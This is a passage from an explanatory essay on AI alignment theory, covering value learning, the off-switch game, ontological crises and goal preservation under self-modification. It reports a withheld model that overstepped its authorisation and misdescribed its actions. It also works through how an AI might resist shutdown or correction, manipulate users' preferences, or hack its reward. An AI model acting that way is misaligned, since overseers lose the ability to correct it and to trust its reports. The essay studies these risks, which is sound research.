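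Developers can already run Kovarik's test on present systems. It measures whether good conduct holds up under pressure, but a failure could still come from a misunderstanding. To tell whether a model knew the limits it overstepped, a tester would have to put it through the same situations twice, asking which actions are permitted in one session and having it do the job in another. The sessions would have to be separate so that the question doesn't serve as a reminder. If the model identified the limits correctly in 96 of 100 tasks and overstepped them in 20, ignorance could explain at most four of the oversteps. In at least 16, the model would have overstepped limits it could identify correctly when asked.

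### A more capable model that overstepped

GPT-6.1 Astra is much more capable than GPT-4 and acts on its own for longer. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release in September 2026, after internal tests. The model tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. In some tests it also described its own actions inaccurately, and it showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor had. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes turned to external tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

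A poor understanding of people probably doesn't explain all of these oversteps, because knowing that an assistant should ask before using an outside service takes much less insight than answering the ethical questions that GPT-4 handled in 2023. But neither article gives failure rates or reports whether the model could have identified the limits when asked, so in some cases it may have misread vague instructions. The tests also don't show that the model had a hidden goal of its own, since it may just have learned to finish jobs.

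Consistent with this last explanation, Digital Trends reports that the new model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If training rewarded completion more reliably than it penalised overstepping, the model would become more persistent but less restrained. This is a guess, since OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause.

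Developers can still shape a model's conduct. After pretraining alone, a model may respond to a question with five more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper. After training on feedback, it answers, or declines if the request is dangerous, and most of its knowledge is unchanged. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that when training makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter its users), that is real evidence of control over its motives. The commenter also asked what anyone knows about how such models work internally that would justify saying they only predict preferences and don't have any.

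A year later, Barnett restated his view with an emphasis on conduct. He wrote that around 2015, many people who thought about AI safety expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly to an extreme, whereas language models usually carry out requests as users intend. That still describes ordinary use fairly well. The Astra tests make it less reassuring for agents with more freedom, because a system that pursues a task past the limits its user set is somewhat like Mickey's broom. The more capable model also did worse than its predecessor, which suggests that good conduct doesn't come automatically with better understanding.

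### What is left of the argument

The third premise is false as a general claim. Language models show that a system can gain a detailed model of everyday human desires before it makes any lasting change to itself.

A defender of the premise could say that it requires a more demanding kind of understanding. Soares held that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough, because the hard part is identifying goals that would still be worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them. Those goals may depend on what people would want after long reflection, and perhaps an AI could work this out only after rewriting itself many times. Whether an AI needs to work it out depends on the AI's job. An assistant that arranges family visits can manage with the ordinary understanding language models have now, but a system with power over everyone's future might need more.

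The fourth premise holds up better. People still write the criteria that guide the changes, and they have to choose the first one, the loss on the next token, before the model understands anything. But they can write the rules for comparing answers after pretraining, when the model already understands a good deal about people, and they can revise those rules between versions. If developers had trained each version of the care-home AI, they could have replaced the smile detector as soon as the residents complained about the photographs. OpenAI likewise held back a model that completed complex tasks better, because it fell short on a separate standard. A system that decided which changes to keep would apply that standard only if its own criterion already included it.

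So the conclusion in step 5 no longer follows as stated. A language model that began to modify itself would already have a good model of people, and its criterion could refer to that model rather than something crude like smiles. A commenter under Barnett's post saw this as the main difference between the older and newer pictures. In the older picture, the AI works out human values only after its builders have finished, so they have no representation of those values inside it to point to. In the newer one, the builders start with parts that already represent those values, though it is hard to point to them accurately with present tools.

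Language models may not have learned human values accurately. When another commenter told Yudkowsky that AI had grasped human concepts earlier than he expected, he replied that deep learning, the method behind language models, is so opaque that its success greatly lowers the chance of solving the problem, while the possible central role of language models raises it only slightly. Developers can't tell from the weights which of Kokotajlo's three goals a trained agent has. If the agent has the wrong goal and preserves it through every later rewrite, it will preserve the mistake as well.

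## Can an AI learn human values without changing its goal?

An AI can learn what people value without changing its goal if the goal refers to those values instead of listing them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines writing a set of values on a sheet of paper, sealing it in an envelope, and giving an AI the goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The AI doesn't know what is on the paper, but it can look for evidence. Its best guess may change as it learns more, but the paper and the goal stay the same.

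Value learning applies this idea to human values. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but assumes fixed values. A value learner is uncertain about both. If this works, step 5 of the argument about seed AIs is much weaker, because the seed could start with the right goal but a poor idea of what it requires.

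### Dewey's formula

LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, traces the method to Daniel Dewey. In place of a single utility function, Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent many candidates and a way of working out how probable each one is. In simplified notation:

value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete history, meaning everything the agent will have done and observed by the end, and U is one candidate utility function. To compute the inner sum, the agent scores a single history with every candidate, weights each score by the candidate's probability given that history, and adds the results. The outer sum averages these totals over all the histories that might follow from the action.

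The programmers supply a fixed list of candidates and a fixed rule, P(U | h), which turns a history into probabilities. The inner sum therefore gives each history one permanent number, so a value learner is mathematically an ordinary agent with one fixed utility function. Its beliefs about what people value change because its history gets longer, just as the chess player's moves changed under Q-learning while its policy stayed the same.

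The probabilities in the formula are those the agent will have at the end of the history, after any learning. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and must judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. The designers must write the rule P(U | h), which fixes in advance which events count as evidence. If they write it well, the agent would not benefit from trying to give itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy. For example, if the drone overwrote the probabilities in its own memory, its history would show the tampering, and under a well-written rule this would not count as evidence about what people want.

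### When a question is worth asking

The care-home AI is considering whether to move a resident to a sunnier room on another floor. Under candidate U₁, she cares most about sunlight, and the move is worth +10. Under candidate U₂, she cares most about living next door to her friend, and the move is worth −20. The AI gives U₁ a probability of 0.6 and U₂ 0.4. It can also ask her first, which subtracts 1 for the trouble, and then move her only if she wants to go.

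Moving her at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Asking first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

So the agent asks. If it instead used its current probabilities to score future events, it would ignore what it could learn from the answer. It would score "ask, hear yes, and move her" at −2 for the move and −1 for the question, and would conclude that asking only makes things worse.

The question can help only by preventing a loss of 20, so its value falls as the AI becomes more confident that the move is right:

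| Probability of U₁ | Move her at once | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.60 | −2 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | Move or ask |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0 | Move |

The AI stops asking once its probability for U₁ is above 0.95, which can happen without anyone answering a question. If it makes four separate observations of the resident, such as seeing her carry her chair to the window, and each is three times as likely under U₁ as under U₂, its probability for U₁ rises from 0.6 to just over 0.99.

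### The off-switch game

The same arithmetic might give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields the action's true value, U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
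- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. The robot can therefore reason that if the person stops it, the action would have been harmful, and it loses nothing that it wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse by waiting, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its incentive to wait is the smaller of two numbers:

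- the probability that the action is good, times its average benefit when it is good
- the probability that the action is bad, times its average harm when it is bad

For the move to the sunny room, the numbers are 6 and 8 when U₁ has a probability of 0.6, so the incentive is 6. At 0.99 they are 9.9 and 0.2, so the incentive falls to 0.2, which is still positive because the game has no penalty for waiting. The care-home AI stopped asking because each question carried a penalty of 1, which is more than 0.2. In the game itself, confidence alone never makes the robot bypass a rational person, but it can make the incentive so small that almost any penalty for waiting would cancel it.

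The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision about the switch as evidence. If it treated that decision as random, waiting would be no better than choosing at random between acting and stopping, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better option itself.

Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want that car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. They model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait becomes:

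Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

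In the care-home example, the AI's confidence strongly affects whether it will ask the resident. Suppose asking has no drawback except that she gives the wrong answer some fraction of the time. At a probability of 0.6, the AI does best to ask unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. At 0.99, it will ignore her even if she is wrong only 2% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, when the person isn't fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

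Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the assumptions about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by taking free information before it decides. But the theorem assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation for any realistic machine, and Neth argues that even a tiny chance of a faulty update creates some situation in which the agent should refuse to learn. An agent that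 gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse, since evidence can mislead. Neth adds that nothing in the design of present language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so it isn't clear that such theorems apply to them.

### What happens once it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person only by waiting to see whether they press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

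*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into an objection to the whole approach. In its example, an AI has three candidate utility functions and has started to act on the first. When the AI sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, it infers that the first candidate is wrong. The other two are now equally likely, and no plan does very well under both.

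Suppose a compromise plan scores 40 under either remaining candidate, while the programmers, who know which candidate is right, would reach 60 on their own. Letting them shut the AI down then beats the compromise. But suppose the AI could score 95 by evading shutdown, studying people until it knew which candidate was right, and then pursuing that one with its superior abilities. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

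Making the AI believe that it can never find out which candidate utility function is right would not keep it deferring to people. It defers only because it expects their behaviour to fit the right candidate. If their behaviour does fit, the AI can learn which candidate is right by watching them. If it doesn't, their wish to shut the AI down is no evidence about which candidate is right. An AI with doubts that no observation could settle would average over the candidates and act like an agent with a single fixed utility function.

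Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI would end up believing. If its learning rule reliably led to what people actually value, an AI that evaded shutdown to reach 95 would be doing well by people's own standards. Arbital likewise supports telling an AI with such a rule to improve itself as fast as it likes. But an off switch is for cases where something has gone wrong, possibly in the learning rule itself. If the care-home AI's probability of 0.99 should be 0.5, its mistaken confidence stops it from asking, and each move it makes loses 5 on average, whereas asking would have gained 4.

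The right answer may not be among the candidate values an AI considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that sincerely tries to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It can learn the colour because it is unsure about it, but all its candidates involve paperclips, so it can't learn that people want something else.

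Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates the effect of one programming error. (CIRL is the mathematical framework behind the off-switch game.) A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a minus sign in the code has become a plus, so the system values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

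In 5% of cases the system is faulty and the action really is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however cleverly the person gives instructions. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system always expects a better result from continuing. The average becomes positive again, at 0.9, if programmers make the system obey the command automatically and it cannot avoid the situations in which the command works.

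Carey's faulty system still learns values, but the error also distorts what it learns. It rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it predicts that a sensible person would recommend that action either way. If the person recommends the safe action instead, the system treats this as a random slip that reveals nothing about their values, and its beliefs don't move towards the truth. Uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that the designers thought to make the system uncertain about. That guarantee is weaker than the theorem about the off-switch game might suggest, though still much better than a fixed goal written by hand.

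### Learning by overwriting the goal

An AI could also learn values by replacing its utility function whenever someone corrected it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes both options. A value-learning agent can update a probability distribution over values, or it can be a series of agents in which each sets the values of the next. Agents of either design might learn from the same corrections, but they would have very different reasons to accept them.

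Suppose that the care-home AI has U₁ as its only utility function and plans to move the resident tomorrow. It predicts that the staff will install U₂ tonight, and that it will then leave her where she is. This correction would reduce its gain under U₁ from 10 to 0, so the AI does better by disconnecting the correction system if doing so loses it less than 10. The version with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would instead give up some utility to receive the same information.

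*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a more extreme case. A system learns what to value from labelled examples, and at some point it gives high ratings to futures full of cheap animatronic figures imitating happy people. It can predict that more training data will lower those ratings and that it will then build fewer figures. If it can also delete the part of itself that learns from the data, it might do so, because it takes whatever action it rates highest. Programmers could try to protect that part from deletion, but Soares doubts this would work against a system powerful enough to understand its own workings.

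An agent that judges the future by its current utility function has a reason to keep that function, and Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this. This is why the second successor in the care home rejected its programmers' correction even though it understood their intentions. A value learner can keep its utility function without harm because that function already includes learning human values, so stopping the learning would lower its utility.

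The value learner may still try to influence what it learns, but it can't expect to gain by this if its learning rule treats the evidence properly. Before asking the resident, the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer will raise the probability of U₁ to 1 and a 40% chance that it will lower it to 0. The probability it expects to hold after asking is therefore 0.6, the same as before, and no honest question can change that average.

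A rule that counts whatever the resident says she wants as the truth about her values would remove this protection. The AI could talk her out of caring about her friend, record that she wants sunlight, and collect 10 with certainty. Soares warns that systems designed to do what their operators mean might manipulate the operators into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. Forbidding all influence wouldn't work, because even a sincere question affects the person who answers it. Someone has to specify which influences are acceptable, which is itself partly a question about human values.

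### Aiming at what people meant

Yudkowsky proposed goal systems of this general kind well before Dewey's formula. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes an AI that treats what its programmers tell it about its goal as evidence about the right goal, so it can recognize errors in its present goal. Suppose a programmer means to write that residents need eight hours of sleep a night but types "eight minutes". A system that installed the instruction as its goal would wake the residents after eight minutes. A system of Yudkowsky's kind could use what it knew about people and typing to conclude that the programmer had made a slip.

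An AI that aims at what its makers meant has a reason to accept their help in correcting it, because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But its makers may be mistaken about what is worth wanting. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes instead that the AI try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act on those wishes where they agree.

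It is sometimes easy to imagine what a person would want if she knew more. A resident refuses a medicine because she thinks it made her ill last year, when a different one did. If she knew that, she would take it. It is much harder to say what she would think about eating meat after hearing every argument. She might reach opposite conclusions depending on the order in which she heard the arguments, and then there would be no single answer for the AI to find.

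Soares discusses building such a system by modeling a person and predicting what they would decide after considering many moral arguments. A powerful search for arguments that change people's minds might find some that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Programmers would want to limit the search to valid arguments, but they would have to define "valid". They can't safely rely on a person to judge validity, because a sufficiently persuasive invalid argument could convince that person it was valid. Soares also notes that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person thinking might itself be sentient, which would raise further ethical problems.

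Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as an informal suggestion that doesn't look like something anyone could write as a simple function of an AI's sense data. As a target for value learning, it has the advantage of staying fixed while people's opinions change. But nobody can tell the AI whether it was right about what humanity would want after a thousand years of thought, the way the resident can tell it whether it was right about the room.

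### When the goal's own terms disappear

A value learner can keep the same rule forever, but its model of the world will change, and people define goals in terms of such a model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. The new model is better, but the agent has no way to apply its goal to it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

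Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, because the sensors stay the same when the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people want the room itself to be warm, and an agent with this goal could heat only the thermometer with a match.

De Blanc's own method leaves the utility function alone and translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. For each new state s, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state o. The agent then scores the new state by averaging:

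new utility of s = Σₒ φ(o | s) · old utility of o

De Blanc looks for a good map by comparing the predictions of the two models. The method translates a state in the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. If the map is good, this prediction will agree with the new model's direct prediction. De Blanc adds up the disagreements over all states and actions, in both directions, together with any disagreements about what the agent will see. A computer then searches for the maps that make the total as small as possible.

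The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best map the search found, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one. New square 2 corresponds to old square 2, and new square 4 to old square 3. The new middle square has no counterpart, so the map divides it almost equally between old squares 2 and 3.

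Two moves show how the check works. From the new square 4, moving right leads to the new square 5. The roundabout route goes from the new square 4 to the old square 3, moves right to the old square 4, and translates back to the new square 5, so the two routes agree. From the new square 2, moving right leads to the new square 3, but the roundabout route leads there with a probability of only 28%, and to the new square 4 with a probability of 72%. Even the best map has some errors like this, because four squares can't behave exactly like five.

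The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect. But the right-hand end is an easy goal to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old square 3, the same map would give a much less obvious answer:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
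|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the old four-square corridor, square 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, those are different squares. The map favours the square one step from the right, which a programmer who had meant "two steps from the left" would think was the wrong goal. Neither model of the corridor shows which the programmer meant, and the programmer may never have had to decide when there were only four squares.

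Other parts of the method are arbitrary too. The search ended at different maps depending on where it started, and de Blanc used the best of ten runs. Another way of measuring disagreement between the models might have favoured a different map. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for one class of simple models and takes too much computation for large ones. It was meant as a starting point for work on the problem.

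To show what could happen without a translation, Soares describes a system that makes diamonds. Its programmers think in terms of atoms and train it on examples labelled with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then develops nuclear physics, and its model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled as an atom, so the tool finds no carbon.

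The system keeps running without reporting an error. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics. In that model, a warehouse full of diamonds and an empty one both score 0. Its scores can differ only in the remaining one-in-a-million case, where fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. The system would therefore devote all its efforts to that possibility and ignore the diamonds in front of it.

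The obvious repair, telling the system that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, works for most purposes. But nuclear physics also distinguishes carbon with six neutrons from carbon with seven, which the atomic model treated as the same. A jeweller wouldn't care about the difference, but some physicists go to great trouble to make diamonds with as little of the heavier kind as possible. Every example in the training data fits both "any carbon" and "only the lighter carbon", so the data can't show which one the system should make.

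Programmers can make the crisis less sudden by describing what they care about in several ways. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes writing the utility function as a set of specifications that the agent matches to things in the model it learns. To specify a particular person, for example, the programmers could supply a name and address, a written description and some photographs. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking, which is safer than confidently pursuing hidden atoms. The programmers also don't have to guess how the agent will represent a person internally. But two things in the new model may both match the description, which then doesn't determine which one the agent should value, as with the middle of the corridor.

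Dewey's formula avoids the crisis on paper because its candidate utility functions score histories of actions and observations, which contain no atoms. But the difficulty returns in defining those functions, since somebody has to specify which histories are ones in which diamonds exist. A value learner has the advantage that it can treat the competing translations as further candidates and ask its programmers, who could tell it at once whether heavy carbon counts.

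People might find it hard to tell an AI exactly what they meant by a word for something they value. Suppose the care-home AI develops a better psychology and finds that "contentment" had covered both how residents feel from moment to moment and how they judge their lives. A demanding visit from the grandchildren might lower the first and raise the second. If the AI asks the staff which they meant, they might truthfully reply that they had never distinguished the two. They can still choose one, and the AI can record their choice, but it would not be learning something they already valued.

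## When does a rational agent leave its own goals alone?

A rational agent leaves its goals alone if it foresees what changing them would do and judges the result by its current goals. Omohundro made this argument in 2008, in the paper on AI drives that Loosemore later attacked. Self-modification is unusually important because it affects everything a system does afterwards. A better search method improves a chess program's play in every later game, so the program has a strong reason to adopt it. Changing the program's goal would also affect every later game, but the effects would be bad by the standard of its current goal.

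Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers what would happen if an arsonist persuaded a book-loving agent to want to burn books. The changed agent would be happy burning them, but the agent deciding whether to accept the change still loves books and can predict the fires, so it would refuse. An agent may also resist a change that is neither malicious nor large. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that a chess robot would resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

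A system that expects its successors to also modify themselves should work out exactly what its goal is and write it down. Its programmers may have left the goal buried in a complicated algorithm, where a later version could easily damage it. Omohundro doubted that designers could avoid these problems by forbidding self-modification. A system that can't edit its own code could build a second agent to do the new computations, or it could run an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, on top of its fixed code and change only what the interpreter runs.

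This informal argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Whether rationality requires that is a philosophical question. Everitt and colleagues asked the more practical questions of which kinds of agent judge the future this way and what happens to those that don't.

### Three ways to score the future

In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action also sets the agent's next policy or utility function. To compare actions, the agent therefore has to predict who will choose its later actions and score the results with some utility function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how each does this.

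Let Uₜ be the utility function that the agent has at step t, and let hₖ be the history up to the end of step k. At step t, each agent values an action at the average, or expectation E, of a discounted sum:

hedonistic: E[Uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γUₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²Uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …], if the present policy chooses all later moves

ignorant: E[Uₜ(hₜ) + γUₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²Uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …], if the present policy chooses all later moves

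realistic: E[Uₜ(hₜ) + γUₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²Uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …], if each later policy chooses its own moves

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function, but predicts the future as if no modification could affect how it acts. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts that a modified successor will act differently.

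Designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the first two kinds of agent. A designer who thinks of the agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically build an ignorant agent. An agent whose model of the world includes self-modification is still ignorant in this sense if it doesn't use that knowledge to score its actions.

### What the chess agent does

The chess agent described earlier can type a command that makes its utility function return 1 forever. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the command, the agent has no reason to play well, and its careless moves earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function. With this discount, a constant score is worth ten times its per-step value in total, so playing well forever is worth 6, playing carelessly forever is worth 1, and scoring 1 at every step is worth 10. The command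 takes effect at the next step, so the agent still earns 0.6 for its current move.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of sending the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Sends it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Declines |

The true result of sending the command is 1.5 in every row when measured by the goal the designer gave the agent, and only the realistic agent calculates this value.

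Theorem 14 generalises the first row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy in any environment, because it reaches the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). Even a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its own careless play would still send the command, because it would also predict that it will rate that play as perfect. Afterwards it might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open when each would happen.

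According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever successor it chooses. It therefore has no reason to send or withhold the command, and could ruin its own play by accident, much as the Mars rover damaged its computer on a rock.

### Why a realistic agent's successors stay as good

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. Let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h, as a realistic agent with the original utility function would calculate it. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal by this measure, then at every later step

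Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

where πₜ is whatever policy the agent has by step t. In words, the action that the current policy chooses is worth exactly as much, by the original goal, as the one that the first policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the first step, and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. π₁ chooses the first action and is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at step t chooses an optimal action, and this action hands control to a successor that would choose worse than π₁ after some observation. After every other observation, the successor can at best equal π₁, because no policy beats an optimal one. The agent could therefore have expected a higher score by making the same chess move but handing control to π₁. This means the action at step t wasn't optimal, which contradicts what we supposed. So the successor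 must choose as well as π₁ after every observation, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

For example, a successor might play exactly like the agent except that it resigns whenever the opponent starts with one rare opening. If the agent gives that opening a probability of one in a thousand, adopting the successor would lower its expected score only slightly, but a perfect maximiser would still refuse.

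The theorem still allows many changes. The agent could switch to a program that finds the same moves faster, or to a utility function that returns half the reward plus a half, which ranks every game in the same order. It could also adopt a policy that would play terribly in positions it never reaches. This is why Everitt and colleagues call the agent's optimal policies "essentially" non-modifying.

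Hibbard proved an earlier version, his Proposition 4, in 2012. He assumed that the agent replaces its policy only with a strictly better one, since any other replacement would be wasted effort. He proved that such an agent never replaces its policy. A strictly better successor would have to do better after some later history, but the agent's policy already picks the best available action and successor after every history.

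Hibbard's result shows that at least one optimal policy leaves itself alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless, however the agent settles ties. This stronger result matters because Hibbard's also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent faces a tie of 6 against 6. Under Hibbard's rule it stays as it is, but if it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would eventually send the command. The realistic agent doesn't need the rule because its options are worth 1.5 and 6.

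Hibbard argues that the same reasoning doesn't stop an agent from improving its beliefs, because the agent can judge each model of the world by how well it fits what has already happened. The agent can't find a better model by forecasting, since it would have to make the forecast with the model it already has. Past events can't be used to test a fixed utility function in this way, so the chess agent can't learn from anything it observes that winning was the wrong thing to want. A value learner is different only because its goal refers to something outside the agent, which the agent can be wrong about.

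### Where the protection stops

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that realistic agents do well by that measure almost by definition. The theorem therefore implies that an agent will preserve a wrong goal just as it would a right one. If the programmers had mistakenly rewarded the chess agent for each legal move instead of for winning, it would reject a corrected goal, as the care-home AI did.

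Realistic agents may also remove parts of themselves that their designers included for good reasons. Designers often make a learning agent try a random move occasionally, so that it doesn't settle too soon on mistaken beliefs about the game. The agent expects each random move to lower its score, so it has a reason to delete the routine. If its beliefs are wrong, it then has one less way to find out. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), building on work by Wang and colleagues, describes a general conflict of this kind, in which changes that raise an agent's expected performance can also erode its ability to learn, until feedback from people no longer has much effect.

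The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. A chess agent that thought the command only cleared the screen would value sending it at 6, as an ignorant agent would, and might well send it. Everitt and colleagues call for a version of the theory in which agents have to learn what modifying themselves does. Real systems have to learn this too, especially those whose goals are spread over billions of weights.

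Another assumption is that what the agent observes, and how much utility it gets, depend only on its moves in the world and never on the modifications themselves. Omohundro had already listed three exceptions to his own argument, and each of them breaks this assumption:

- A utility function might reward the agent for having a particular utility function stored inside it. He thought this too obscure a design for anyone to want.
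- A utility function might take up so much storage that deleting a part the agent never expects to use would free resources for its goal.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let its opponents see it, as a deterrent. He credits this case to Carl Shulman.

In the last case, other agents react to the change itself. Omohundro later added that a very poor system might accept a marketer's payment to promote some products, and that a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goal to destruction. Suppose the chess robot's owner will unplug it after this move unless it takes up checkers, which would halve its chess score to 0.3 a step. If it refuses, it gets only the 0.6 for its current move, whereas if it agrees, it gets 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, so it should accept. It is still judging the change by its present goal of playing chess, which is better served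 by half as much chess than by none.

### Tampering with the score instead of the goal

An agent can also keep its utility function and corrupt what goes into it. The chess agent's utility function returns the latest reward, which comes from a chess program outside the agent. If the agent hacks that program to report a reward of 1 at every step after the current one, its utility function doesn't change. The realistic value of the hack is 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, which is more than 6. So the realistic agent won't change its goal to "always 1", but it will hack the program so that its existing goal returns 1 forever. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this case, which they call wireheading and treat separately from self-modification.

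*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering with the reward is rational for an agent that takes maximising it seriously. The prospect of tampering later would also give the agent a reason to preserve itself, deceive people and gain enough power to tamper safely. For people, the outcome could be about as bad as if the agent's goal had changed.

Omohundro's remedy was to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its register of wins can simply increase that number, but doing so doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win games. Hibbard developed a version in which the agent scores the state of the world according to its learned model, and he tested it against a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

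In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches a switch that it can observe. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it uses the delusion box, it can no longer see the switch, so it guesses every time and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box alone. Hibbard demonstrated this with two examples but didn't prove it for agents in general. He also pointed out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to look.

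### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 applies to an agent whose first policy is already optimal. That makes it an odd model of self-improvement, because such an agent cannot improve its policy. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove that a nearly optimal agent will nearly keep its goal if it has some kinds of imperfection, but not if it has others.

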